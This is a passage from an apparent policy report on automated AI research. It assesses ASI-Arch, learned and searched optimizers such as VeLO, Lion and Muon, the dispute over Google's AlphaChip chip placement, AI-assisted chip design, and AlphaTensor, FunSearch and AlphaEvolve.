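"State of the art" here means better than the designs the group chose for comparison in its own test. At 1.3 billion weights, the best design averaged 52.01% across 14 benchmarks, against 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human design tested. Its gain over DeltaNet was therefore nearly three times Mamba2's, as claimed, but still just under one percentage point. Most of that gain came from benchmarks that the system had used during the search. On six new ones, the five finalists beat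 DeltaNet by an average of only 0.29 points. Gated DeltaNet, which its designers presented as an improvement on earlier designs, scored below plain DeltaNet in the same table, so differences of this size may be largely noise.

The group first released the paper as "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", after the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, but later gave it a title that fits the evidence better. Reviewers for the Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper in 2026, so it has had some outside scrutiny. The system's results also seem repeatable, since Xu and colleagues ran it twice more with a different LLM and it progressed similarly.

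There is weak evidence that ASI-Arch's 105 designs have not spread far. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes another automated search, which evaluated only 63 candidates. It produced a design that beat three existing ones and still worked well at 1.3 billion weights. None of those three came from ASI-Arch. A breakthrough would probably have become the standard comparison within a year.

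The number of successful designs ASI-Arch found rose roughly in line with the number of experiments and the compute they used, with no sign of acceleration. About 52% of the design ideas came from the human-written papers in its collection, according to an LLM that Xu and colleagues used to classify them. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that searches for better training data and training algorithms as well as architectures. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, and unlike the original controller, both systems depend on general language models.

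### Learned optimizers and VeLO

Engineers call the loss's sensitivity to a weight that weight's gradient. They call the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights an optimizer, which is a different sense of the word from "narrow optimizer". The simplest hand-written rule is

new weight = old weight − α × gradient,

where α is the learning rate. AdamW, long the standard rule for language models, is more elaborate. For each weight it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. Weights whose gradients are always small can therefore still move. AdamW also shrinks every weight a little at each step, which engineers call weight decay.

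A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network:

new weight = old weight − U(gradient, other information; θ).

The hand-written rule has one adjustable number, α. Here θ stands for all the weights of the network U, and another training process has to find them. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, describe the largest attempt so far, which used two nested loops:

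1. In the inner loop, VeLO with its current θ trains a model from start to finish.
2. The model's final loss becomes the score for θ.
3. The system repeats this with slightly altered versions of θ on a great variety of tasks, and estimates which changes to θ lower the final loss.
4. In the outer loop, it shifts θ in that direction and starts again.

Google trained VeLO on tasks that included image classifiers, small language models and other learned optimizers. The training ran on between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks and used roughly 4,000 chip-months. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, put that at about ten times the computation used for GPT-3. GPT-3 took around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so VeLO took about 3 × 10²⁴, or about 1/300 of Aguirre's training cap.

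VeLO trained small models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks in a test set, each short enough to finish on one chip within an hour. It was more than four times faster on about half of the tasks and more than 16 times faster on 14%. On over 85% of them, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 trials with a strong hand-written rule.

Metz and colleagues report that VeLO, a learned optimizer, fell behind the usual hand-written rules once models passed about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-written rule that used a quarter as much data per step. Very few of the tasks VeLO was trained on had involved models with even 25 million weights. It also did badly in reinforcement learning and in training runs longer than about 200,000 steps. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023)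 notes that users have to tell VeLO the total number of training steps in advance, so it doesn't entirely remove the need to choose settings.

Newer learned optimizers take very little compute to train by comparison. Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours on tiny image-classification tasks, and it then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights stably and better than AdamW did. They achieved this partly by leaving less for Celo2 to learn, since people still choose its learning rate and it borrows a processing step from Muon, a hand-written rule from 2024. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes a further improved version that beat tuned AdamW on every task, but Muon still reached the lowest loss at 1.3 billion weights.

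### Lion, an update rule found by program search

Google researchers took a different approach with Lion in 2023. They used evolutionary search over short programs, so the result was a formula people can read. Wen and colleagues give it, leaving out weight decay, as

new weight = old weight − η × sign(β m + (1 − β) g),

where η is the learning rate, g is the current gradient, m is a running average of past gradients and β sets the balance between them. The sign function keeps only the direction, so a gradient of 0.5 and one of 0.0005 produce steps of the same size. Lion stores one running average per weight where AdamW stores two, which saves memory.

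Lion's discoverers claimed it beat Adam on a wide range of tasks. Wen and colleagues found that it roughly matched AdamW, with a slowdown of at most 5%, and that its disadvantage grew with model size. Lion also needed a weight decay of about 0.6 where AdamW needed 0.1, so copying AdamW's settings would make it look worse than it is. The program search found a compact, usable rule that saves memory but gives little or no speedup on language models.

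### Testing the claimed speedups

Researchers have claimed that many new update rules train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. These claims are hard to judge because a new rule can look faster simply because it was given better settings. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argues that the lack of a convincing way to compare training algorithms had stalled progress, and introduces the AlgoPerf benchmark to provide one.

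AlgoPerf measures how long each training algorithm takes to reach a target score on eight tasks, including image recognition, speech recognition and translation, with identical hardware and limits on tuning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which had 18 entries from 10 teams. One division allowed five tuning trials. Its winner, a version of a hand-written rule called Shampoo, trained models about 28% faster on average than the baseline. In the other division, training was fully automatic and any tuning counted as training time. Only one entry beat the baseline there, by about 8%.

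Shampoo and Muon are matrix-based rules. Most of a network's weights form matrices, which are grids of numbers. AdamW adjusts each number separately, while these rules use the structure of the whole grid. Muon, for example, evens out an update so that rare directions of change get as large a step as common ones.

Wen and colleagues carefully tuned eleven rules and tested them on language models. They measured speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same final loss, divided by the amount the new rule used. The best matrix-based rules achieved a speedup of about 1.4 at 100 million weights, which saves 29% of the data, but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion, which saves 9%. This measure leaves out the extra computation in each step. Good implementations keep that below 10%, but it could still cancel almost all of the gain at 1.2 billion weights. A projection from their results put Muon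 slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights.

Qiu and colleagues think incorrect scaling of the settings explains much of this decline. When they adjusted learning rates by μP and reduced weight decay for wider models, three matrix-based rules kept a speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. Without these adjustments, the speedup quickly disappeared. The speedup therefore depends partly on hyperparameter transfer, which casts doubt on any projection from models with the wrong settings for their size.

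Results from 2026 mostly support a lasting but moderate gain. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, held the overall size of each weight matrix fixed during training. This raised Muon's gain at 1.2 billion weights from about 10% to between 20% and 30%. At 8 billion, the modified rule finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, contrary to the earlier projection for plain Muon. However, both runs used hand-picked settings, so this single comparison is encouraging but less reliable than the carefully tuned comparisons in the 2025 study.

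*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) changed how weight decay falls during training. With this change, the Muon optimizer reached the same loss in about 30% fewer steps on a model with 932 million weights, and the benefit generally grew with model size. The change takes a few lines of code. Apte notes that another researcher had already proposed the same rule for different reasons.

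An optimizer that makes more progress per step may not save training time if each step takes longer. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on a different type of model, with between 1.3 and 15 billion weights. Muon ended with a lower loss at every size, but its steps took longer, and over much of the run AdamW reached the same loss sooner. Faster code for Muon's calculations would help, and the kernel optimizers in "Automated writing of GPU kernels" could write it.

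Muon's savings in the main training run may lead to worse results later, when developers fine-tune the model on more specialised data. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that, with enough initial training data, models trained with AdamW had a lower loss after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon and forgot less of what they had learned. The larger the model, the less data it took for AdamW to overtake Muon.

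People designed all the update rules that did best in these comparisons. Automated search has produced usable rules, but none has yet beaten the experts' rules on large language models. The savings fall well short of half the cost of training, and a developer can get each one only once. "What a faster component does to the cost of training a general model" explains how these savings combine with other gains.

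### What frontier developers use

Several developers of open models, which anyone can download, have published their training methods. Apte lists three of the largest such models, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which have between 355 billion and 1.6 trillion weights. Their developers all used Muon for most of the weight matrices and AdamW for some other parts. None used a learned optimizer or Lion as the main update rule. Muon has spread quickly. In 2025, Wen and colleagues named only Kimi K2 as a notable exception to AdamW's dominance.

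Developers also commonly predict a large model's hyperparameters from small runs, according to Wen and colleagues, who cite DeepSeek's work among others. Instead of using μP, developers often fit a curve to the best settings at several model sizes. Both methods use searches on small models, which take relatively little compute, to help determine how large models train.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the update rules or tuning methods behind their leading models. Jakub Pachocki, who later became OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote *Tensor Programs V*, so people at OpenAI knew about μP early on, but that does not show whether the company uses μP to train its current models.

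## Chip placement and automated chip design

A better update rule reduces the computation that a training run needs, while a better chip makes each computation cheaper or faster for everyone who trains on it. Chip designers have used narrow optimizers for decades. In 2020 Google announced the best-known one, a reinforcement-learning program later named AlphaChip that arranges parts of Google's AI chips. Google says AlphaChip beats human experts. Other researchers have disputed this for years, and outsiders can't settle the matter because Google keeps its chip designs secret.

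### Why macro placement is hard

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or an arithmetic unit. A list called the netlist records the components in a block and the wires between them. Most components are standard cells, tiny circuits that each carry out a simple logical operation. The others are macros, which are much larger and usually hold memory. A block can contain a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells.

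Macro placement means choosing where each macro goes on the chip. Connected parts should be close together, because long wires slow down signals and use more power, but there must be enough room for the wires. Standard cells are so small that older programs can treat them as points and position them well once the macros are in place, but macros are too big to treat this way.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the *Nature* paper that made Google's method famous, gives the example of placing 1,000 clusters of components on a grid with 1,000 cells. There are 1,000! ways to do this, which is more than 10²⁵⁰⁰. By comparison, a common estimate for the number of possible games of Go is about 10³⁶⁰. Commercial design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, and human designers repeat the cycle of layout and evaluation for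 months.

People have been writing programs for this problem since the 1960s. One old method is simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and keeps the changes that help. To avoid getting stuck with a mediocre layout, it also keeps some harmful changes, but fewer as the run continues. RePlAce, a more recent academic program, treats components as electric charges that push each other apart.

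### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip treats placement as a game in which each move puts down one macro:

1. The program groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters. It then represents the block as a graph, where the macros and clusters are nodes and the connections between them are edges.
2. A neural network assigns each node a set of numbers and repeatedly updates them using the node's neighbours. The numbers come to describe the node's place in the whole circuit.
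3. The program takes the macros one at a time, largest first. For each one, the network gives a probability to every cell of a grid, which has about 30 rows and 30 columns on average. The program rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area more than 60% full, then picks one of the rest.
4. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler program positions the clusters as if springs connected them.
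5. The program calculates a reward for the finished layout and uses it to train the network. Every earlier move earns zero.

The reward is

R = −Wirelength − λ × Congestion − γ × Density.

The program estimates wirelength by drawing the smallest rectangle around each set of connected points and adding its width and height. If a wire joins points at (2, 3), (7, 4) and (5, 9), the rectangle covers six columns and seven rows, so the estimate is 13. Congestion is the share of available wiring space the wires would use in the most crowded tenth of the grid. Density is how tightly the components are packed. Mirhoseini and colleagues set both λ and γ to 0.01.

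Engineers call this estimate, without the minus signs, the proxy cost, because it stands in for their actual goal of a small, fast chip that uses little power. AlphaChip needs tens of thousands of practice layouts, so it scores them with the proxy cost, which takes milliseconds to compute, instead of commercial software, which takes hours per layout.

AlphaChip can also apply what it learns from one block to another, which simulated annealing cannot do. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's TPU chips, a step called pre-training. They then gave it up to six more hours on each new block.

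AlphaChip only places components, so it is narrow by Aguirre's definitions. Its pre-training used 20 GPUs, which would have performed about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP even at their theoretical peak speed throughout. Aguirre's training cap is over two million times higher, so AlphaChip would probably qualify for the compute safe harbor.

### Google's comparison with its own engineers

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks that it had not seen in training. They compared its layouts with those Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU. In this table, "worst delay" is how late the slowest signal arrives, in trillionths of a second. Lower is better in every column, and AlphaChip's figure comes first.

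| Block | Worst delay | Power (watts) | Wirelength (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 / 136 | 3.59 / 3.74 | 51.29 / 51.12 |
| 2 | 59 / 75 | 3.13 / 3.56 | 59.11 / 62.92 |
| 3 | 11 / 18 | 1.38 / 1.42 | 20.80 / 20.74 |
| 4 | 52 / 58 | 2.21 / 2.17 | 28.50 / 29.16 |
| 5 | 68 / 107 | 3.28 / 3.23 | 36.59 / 37.99 |

AlphaChip's layouts had a smaller worst delay than the engineers' on all five blocks, but the engineers' layouts had a lower total delay across all late signals on three of them. AlphaChip reduced power by 12% on block 2. The other differences in power were 4% or less, and on two blocks its layout used slightly more power than the engineers'. The paper's claim that its layouts are "superior or comparable" to human ones is reasonable for these blocks, but the improvement in the chip itself was mostly modest. The clearer gain was in design time, since AlphaChip needed six hours and the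 engineers had needed months.

The same paper reports that RePlAce produced unusable layouts for three of the five blocks. That comparison became a main point of dispute.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to reproduce Google's method at the University of California, San Diego. Google had released code in 2022, but outsiders couldn't read the source code for two important parts, so the group worked out what those parts did and rewrote them. It then compared Google's method with simulated annealing, RePlAce, human experts and two newer programs, including a commercial one from the chip-software company Cadence. None of the designs used in the tests were Google's.

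They also found that Google's code differed from its paper. For example, the code set λ to 0.5 and γ to 1.0, and Google engineers advised them to use 0.5 for both. Google's published result for a processor called Ariane has a wirelength cost of 0.098, a density cost of 0.511 and a congestion cost of 0.868. Wirelength makes up 12% of the total with both weights at 0.5, but would make up 88% with both at the paper's 0.01, assuming the paper and the code measure the three costs on the same scale. Someone who followed the paper exactly might therefore have trained the program for a rather different goal.

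Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, published a harsher critique in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. He compared the *Nature* paper with the San Diego study and with an unpublished manuscript from inside Google, which claimed that well-implemented simulated annealing beat AlphaChip. He alleged that the *Nature* research could not be reproduced, that its results were reported selectively, and that its test data was probably contaminated.

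AlphaChip's creators replied the same month in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), which denies all of this and says that Markov offers no evidence for it. They add that he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose that he had co-written the unpublished manuscript. They say a Google committee had refused to publish the manuscript because its experiments did not support its conclusions.

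Their objections to the San Diego study are more useful for judging the method:

- The study did no pre-training. On Ariane, Google's untrained network took 48 hours to get close to what the pre-trained one produced in six.
- It used 26 programs to collect practice layouts, where Google had used 512, and eight GPUs where Google had used 16.
- It stopped some training runs before the results had levelled off.
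- Its test designs used older manufacturing processes. Engineers label these processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. The study used 45 and 12, while Google's blocks were below 7.

*Nature* had meanwhile reviewed the paper again. It posted a warning note in September 2023 and removed the note a year later, when it published an addendum by the AlphaChip team. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor at the journal who wrote that "there is little that actually needs correcting". The outcome of the review counts against the accusations of misconduct, but it is weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats other methods, because reviewers check a paper's reasoning and don't normally rerun its experiments.

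In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Goldie and Mirhoseini (2024) announced the addendum, the method's new name, and a pre-trained network that anyone could download. The network allowed the San Diego group to answer the first objection directly.

### The second San Diego study

In December 2025, a peer-reviewed journal accepted *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues' revision of their 2023 paper. They repeated their tests, this time starting from Google's pre-trained network, using 256 collecting programs and training for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest. They kept eight GPUs, citing advice from Google's researchers that eight were enough. They also added designs for a 7-nanometre process.

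The group tested three designs in three manufacturing processes, making nine cases. Simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of them, and versions of AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three. But the pre-trained AlphaChip had less total delay than simulated annealing in six cases. On the two larger designs, human experts beat it in five cases out of six.

These results are for one of those larger designs, a processor called BlackParrot, at 45 nanometres. "Total delay" is the sum of how late each late signal is, in billionths of a second. In the last column, each GPU counts as ten ordinary processors (CPUs).

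| Method | Proxy cost | Wirelength (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total delay | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's program | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | – |

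The human experts had the worst proxy cost but the least delay. AlphaChip had the second-best proxy cost, but its finished layout had the longest wires and used the most power. Results were similar on the 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot, where AlphaChip's wires were 36% longer than the experts' and its total delay was four times as large. The optimizer did well on its evaluator's score but badly on what the engineers wanted, much as EURISKO's fleets suited the rules of a game better than a real sea battle.

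Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts with good proxy costs and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking by real results. The correlation was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and below 0.1 for both measures of delay, where 1 would mean the rankings agreed completely and 0 that they were unrelated. Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this test because it left out layouts with poor proxy costs, and including them might well raise the correlation. But an optimizer has to choose among good layouts by the end of its search, so a score that can't rank them is a weakness.

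*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that a good layout also depends on things such as power delivery, and favours learning the reward from human experts' layouts.

The San Diego group is unlikely to have run AlphaChip badly. On the one 7-nanometre example that Google has made public, the group got a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's published 0.787. Simulated annealing did better still, at 0.750. The group also found that pre-training saved little time on three versions of Ariane, contrary to Google's results, though it did help on a design with 532 macros, where training from scratch failed.

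Some of Google's defence is still valid. Google now recommends a newer program for positioning the standard cells, and the revised paper leaves that program out of the main comparison because the aim was to test the original claims. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up that Goldie and Mirhoseini co-wrote, reports that AlphaChip with this newer program beat academic tools on public test designs. The Decoder reported that Google also advises users to pre-train on their own blocks. The San Diego group tried this with variations of a single design and got worse results than with Google's network, but a chip company with hundreds of old designs might do better.

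Overall, the public evidence favours the critics on whether AlphaChip beats good conventional software on public designs, but it doesn't settle whether AlphaChip was better for Google's own chips.

### What outsiders cannot check

Google has never released the TPU blocks used in its main results or the 20 blocks used for pre-training, so nobody outside Google can repeat the experiment in the *Nature* paper. Cheng and colleagues say they knew of no published reproduction by an outside group as of November 2025. Goldie and colleagues respond that a second team at Google reproduced the results before the code came out.

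Google's most relevant evidence is also private. In May 2020 it compared AlphaChip with two leading commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing where they came from, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one program by 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with four ties. Human experts' layouts came second overall. The test was sensibly designed and judged the final results instead of the proxy cost. But Google hasn't named the two programs or published the layouts, because the software licences forbid public comparisons.

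Goldie and colleagues complained in turn that their San Diego critics did not share the netlists needed to repeat the main results of the group's first study, even after more than ten requests. The group has since published the data and scripts for its revised study, though one of the three manufacturing processes remains confidential.

### Use in Google's TPUs

Google uses AlphaChip, however it ranks against other programs. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in TPU v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. Google's Axion processor, which is not an AI chip, has seven. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would not risk a project worth billions of dollars to make a research paper look good, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the program.

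That is a good argument that the layouts were at least as good as what the TPU team would otherwise have used, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip is the best method available. Engineers can compare several layouts for each block and use the best one, so a program can be worth having even if its layouts are worse on most blocks. Google might also have done as well with a newer commercial program, and nobody outside the company can find out. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, a 2026 survey of AI in chipmaking, notes that Google has said little about AlphaChip's progress since 2024.

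AlphaChip's role in designing a TPU is also limited, because it doesn't decide what the chip computes or how its main units work together. AlphaEvolve later changed the logic of a TPU circuit, which is a different task from placement (covered in "Automated discovery of algorithms, from AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve").

The outcome of this dispute matters little for a ban on general AI. If the critics are right, the best placement programs are conventional ones such as Cadence's, which are just as narrow as AlphaChip and need far less computing. In the San Diego tests, Cadence's program produced shorter wires than the human experts in all nine cases, although the experts had less total delay in seven. The size of the effect matters more, and placement alone will not make AI training dramatically cheaper. Across the nine cases, switching from AlphaChip to the layout with the lowest power cut power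 by at most about 8%.

### From placement tools to whole-chip design

The three main suppliers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, added machine learning to their products in the early 2020s. According to Tom's Hardware, these first tools took an existing design and tried many ways to place and wire its components, learning from earlier runs. Engineers still set the goals and ran each tool. By 2024, Cadence and Synopsys reported that customers had finished hundreds of chips with these tools.

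Newer products use AI agents that can write circuit code, run the design tools, read the results and try again. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites two announced in February 2026, Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent and a set of agents for Siemens's Questa One. These systems cover much more of the design process than AlphaChip does, so they are harder to call narrow.

OpenAI has given the most specific figures for a chip that has gone to a manufacturer. People still designed the architecture of its Jalapeño chip, but OpenAI says AI helped it go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Tom's Hardware reports that the AI-assisted designs improved one type of multiplier by 56% and two other arithmetic circuits by 21% and 10% compared with human versions, and made the units that multiply matrices 10% smaller. These are OpenAI's own figures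 for individual parts, so the whole chip will have improved by less than the best of them.

Goldie and Mirhoseini left to found Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025. The company wants AI to design chips by itself and to lay out a whole chip at once instead of block by block. It raised $35 million and then $300 million, at a valuation of $4 billion, according to Infobae's coverage of the founders' appearance at a technology conference. Nvidia is an investor. Goldie said that designing a chip in a week would make it worthwhile to build specialized chips for many more uses.

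Ricursive's immediate plans are narrower than its long-term aim. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, reports that Ricursive's software takes over after people have specified the chip, written the circuit code and tested it. Infobae reports that the company has announced no new contracts with manufacturers and no dates for mass production. The company's valuation therefore mostly reflects its founders' record and investors' hopes.

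Architect Labs made a bolder claim in August 2026, saying its AI had designed almost all of an AI accelerator named Redwood. Two people wrote the specification, and the system produced the circuit code, tests and low-level software in under two weeks. After a change to the specification, a new version took less than 48 hours, according to the Russian article *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* ("AI designed a chip for AI by itself").

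No factory has made Redwood, however. It runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire with software to imitate other circuits, usually at a lower speed. On a small language model, the FPGA version produced 12.1 tokens a second, while Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano produced 28. Architect Labs predicts that a manufactured Redwood would reach 49 tokens a second and do 3.4 times as much work per watt as the Jetson.

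The prediction of 49 is almost exactly what the FPGA result would be if the clock ran four times as fast, at about the speed of the Jetson's, and nothing else limited performance. In a real chip, memory may not keep up with a faster clock, and power use is hard to predict before manufacture. The Jetson is also a small, low-power computer for devices such as robots, not one of the chips that companies use to train large models. Redwood is an impressive demonstration of design speed, but so far it provides little evidence about whether AI can design a better training chip.

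Architect Labs also ran a language model on Redwood and had it look for improvements to its own operations, and it found several. This is a small example of the loop between AI and chips discussed in "Whether the gains compound".

### Which stages faster design shortens

AI chip designers have to guess what AI models will need two to five years later, as Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Quicker design would make those guesses easier, but design is only the first part of the process.

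| Stage | What happens | Does better design software shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | People decide what the chip should do and how its main parts fit together | Somewhat, by testing more options |
| Circuit code | Engineers describe the logic in code | Yes |
| Verification | Engineers check that the code matches the specification | Yes |
| Synthesis, placement and wiring | Software turns the code into components, positions them and connects them | Yes; AlphaChip does part of this |
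| Final checks | Engineers confirm timing, power and manufacturing rules before tape-out | Yes |
| Fabrication | A factory builds the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer | No |
| Packaging | A factory joins each chip to its memory and outside connections | No |
| Testing and volume production | Engineers test the first chips, then factories increase output | Only by preventing design errors |

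The last three stages take a long time. Google's layouts for Trillium went to tape-out in October 2022, and the company announced the chip in May 2024, about 19 months later. Part of that gap may be due to when Google chose to announce it. If a company needed nine months for design, as OpenAI did, and 19 months for everything after it, using AI to cut the design time to two weeks would shorten the total from 28 months to about 19 and a half, a reduction of less than a third.

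Better verification programs can save more time when they catch a serious error before fabrication. If engineers find the error afterward, they have to correct the design and send it through the factory again, which adds months.

Faster design doesn't increase how many chips factories can make. Training chips need the most advanced factories and packaging lines, which take years to build. They also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that only three companies make in large amounts. If memory is scarce, a company with ten excellent new designs still can't make more chips than its memory supply allows.

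Better designs can, however, get more out of the same supply. Goldie gives this as a reason for founding Ricursive. She expects demand for computing to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years and doesn't want to meet it by building 10,000 times as many data centres. If a new layout made a chip 10% smaller at the same speed, a factory could fit roughly 10% more chips on each wafer. A developer who wanted to train a prohibited model would still need to get those chips, and governments can restrict both the chips and the software for designing them (covered in "Rules aimed at the optimizers and at their use").

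## Automated discovery of algorithms, from AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

Training a neural network consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a way to do them with less computation would let any chip do more training. Google DeepMind has built three programs that search for better algorithms, or step-by-step procedures for a calculation. AlphaTensor (2022) searches only for ways to multiply matrices. FunSearch (2023) uses an LLM to write short functions for a range of problems, and AlphaEvolve (2025) uses stronger LLMs to edit whole programs. Google uses AlphaEvolve to optimize its own data centres, chips and AI training, and now sells access to it.

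### AlphaTensor's multiplication game

The usual method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. His method also works on larger matrices. A 4×4 matrix, for example, can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Using the method on the blocks, and again each time two blocks are multiplied, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64.

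Mathematicians can describe the multiplication of two matrices of a given size as a three-dimensional grid of numbers, called a tensor. An algorithm like Strassen's corresponds to a way of writing that tensor as a sum of very simple tensors. Each simple tensor stands for one multiplication, so a shorter sum gives an algorithm that needs fewer multiplications.

AlphaTensor treats the search for a short sum as a single-player game. The game starts with the tensor for the multiplication, and each move subtracts one simple tensor. The player has to reach a grid of zeros and loses a point for every move. A neural network learned to play by reinforcement learning, much as DeepMind's earlier programs had learned Go and chess. Whenever it reaches zero, the subtracted tensors add up to the original, so the algorithm is certain to be correct.

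AlphaTensor found an algorithm for 4×4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, but it works only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. The record for ordinary numbers stayed at 49. AlphaTensor is as narrow as AlphaChip, since it can only play this game.

### FunSearch

Few problems can be turned into a game this easily. FunSearch instead searches through computer programs, which can express a solution to almost any problem where a computer can check the answer. People write most of the program and leave one function for the LLM to write. In a packing problem, for instance, that function might score how well each box suits the next item, and the rest of the program would put the item in the highest-scoring box.

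The LLM receives some of the best functions so far and writes a new one. If the new function does well when an evaluator runs it, the system keeps it for later prompts. This is evolutionary search like Koza's, with an LLM making the changes.

FunSearch still needed millions of attempts for a typical problem, according to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced its successor. It could handle functions of up to about 20 lines, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve edits programs of hundreds of lines in any language, can spend hours testing each one on AI chips, and usually needs only thousands of attempts. It also does better with stronger LLMs, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

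### AlphaEvolve's loop

1. An engineer supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The engineer also writes the evaluator and can add background such as equations or research papers.
2. AlphaEvolve takes one program from its database to improve and several others as examples. It combines them with their scores and the instructions into a prompt.
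3. An LLM proposes an edit, usually as a passage of existing code and the text to replace it with. Google used two of its Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the new program on easy tests. Only promising programs go on to the slower tests.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database, and starts again from step 2.

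In simplified code, the loop is:

```
database.add(seed, evaluate(seed))
while budget remains:
    parent, examples = database.choose()
    prompt = task + examples + parent    # each with its scores
    edit   = LLM(prompt)
    child  = apply(edit, parent)
    if quick_test(child) is good enough:
        database.add(child, evaluate(child))
return database.best()
```

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve keeps some weaker programs because they may lead to better ones later. Its database draws on two older methods, island models and MAP-Elites. An island model keeps several groups of programs that develop separately and occasionally exchange members. MAP-Elites sorts programs by their features and keeps the best program of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and complexity as examples of these features.

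Suppose two short programs score 90 and 88 and a long one scores 70. If only two can be kept, a simple ranking drops the long one, while MAP-Elites keeps it and drops the short program that scored 88.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and tested it on the matrix-multiplication problem. The results got worse when the LLM always started from the original program, when the prompt contained no background, and when the system used only a small LLM. AlphaEvolve should therefore improve whenever Google's general models do. "Whether today's best optimizers count as narrow" discusses whether containing a general model makes the whole system general.

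### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve tackled AlphaTensor's problem by improving a program that searches for the short sums, rather than searching for them itself. The program uses gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. The evaluator ran each version of the program from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it did so. The evaluator also rounded the numbers to whole or half values, so that any algorithm it accepted was exact.

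The winning program was 15 edits away from the original. AlphaEvolve had replaced Adam with AdamW, added random noise to help the search explore, and added a penalty for numbers far from whole or half values. It improved on the best known algorithms for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. Its algorithm for 4×4 complex matrices used 48 multiplications instead of 49. For 3×3 matrices, it only matched the 1976 record of 23.

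Google presented the 48-multiplication algorithm as the first improvement in 56 years, which is correct if we count only algorithms that, like Strassen's, can be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. Novikov and colleagues note in a footnote that algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those can't be used this way.

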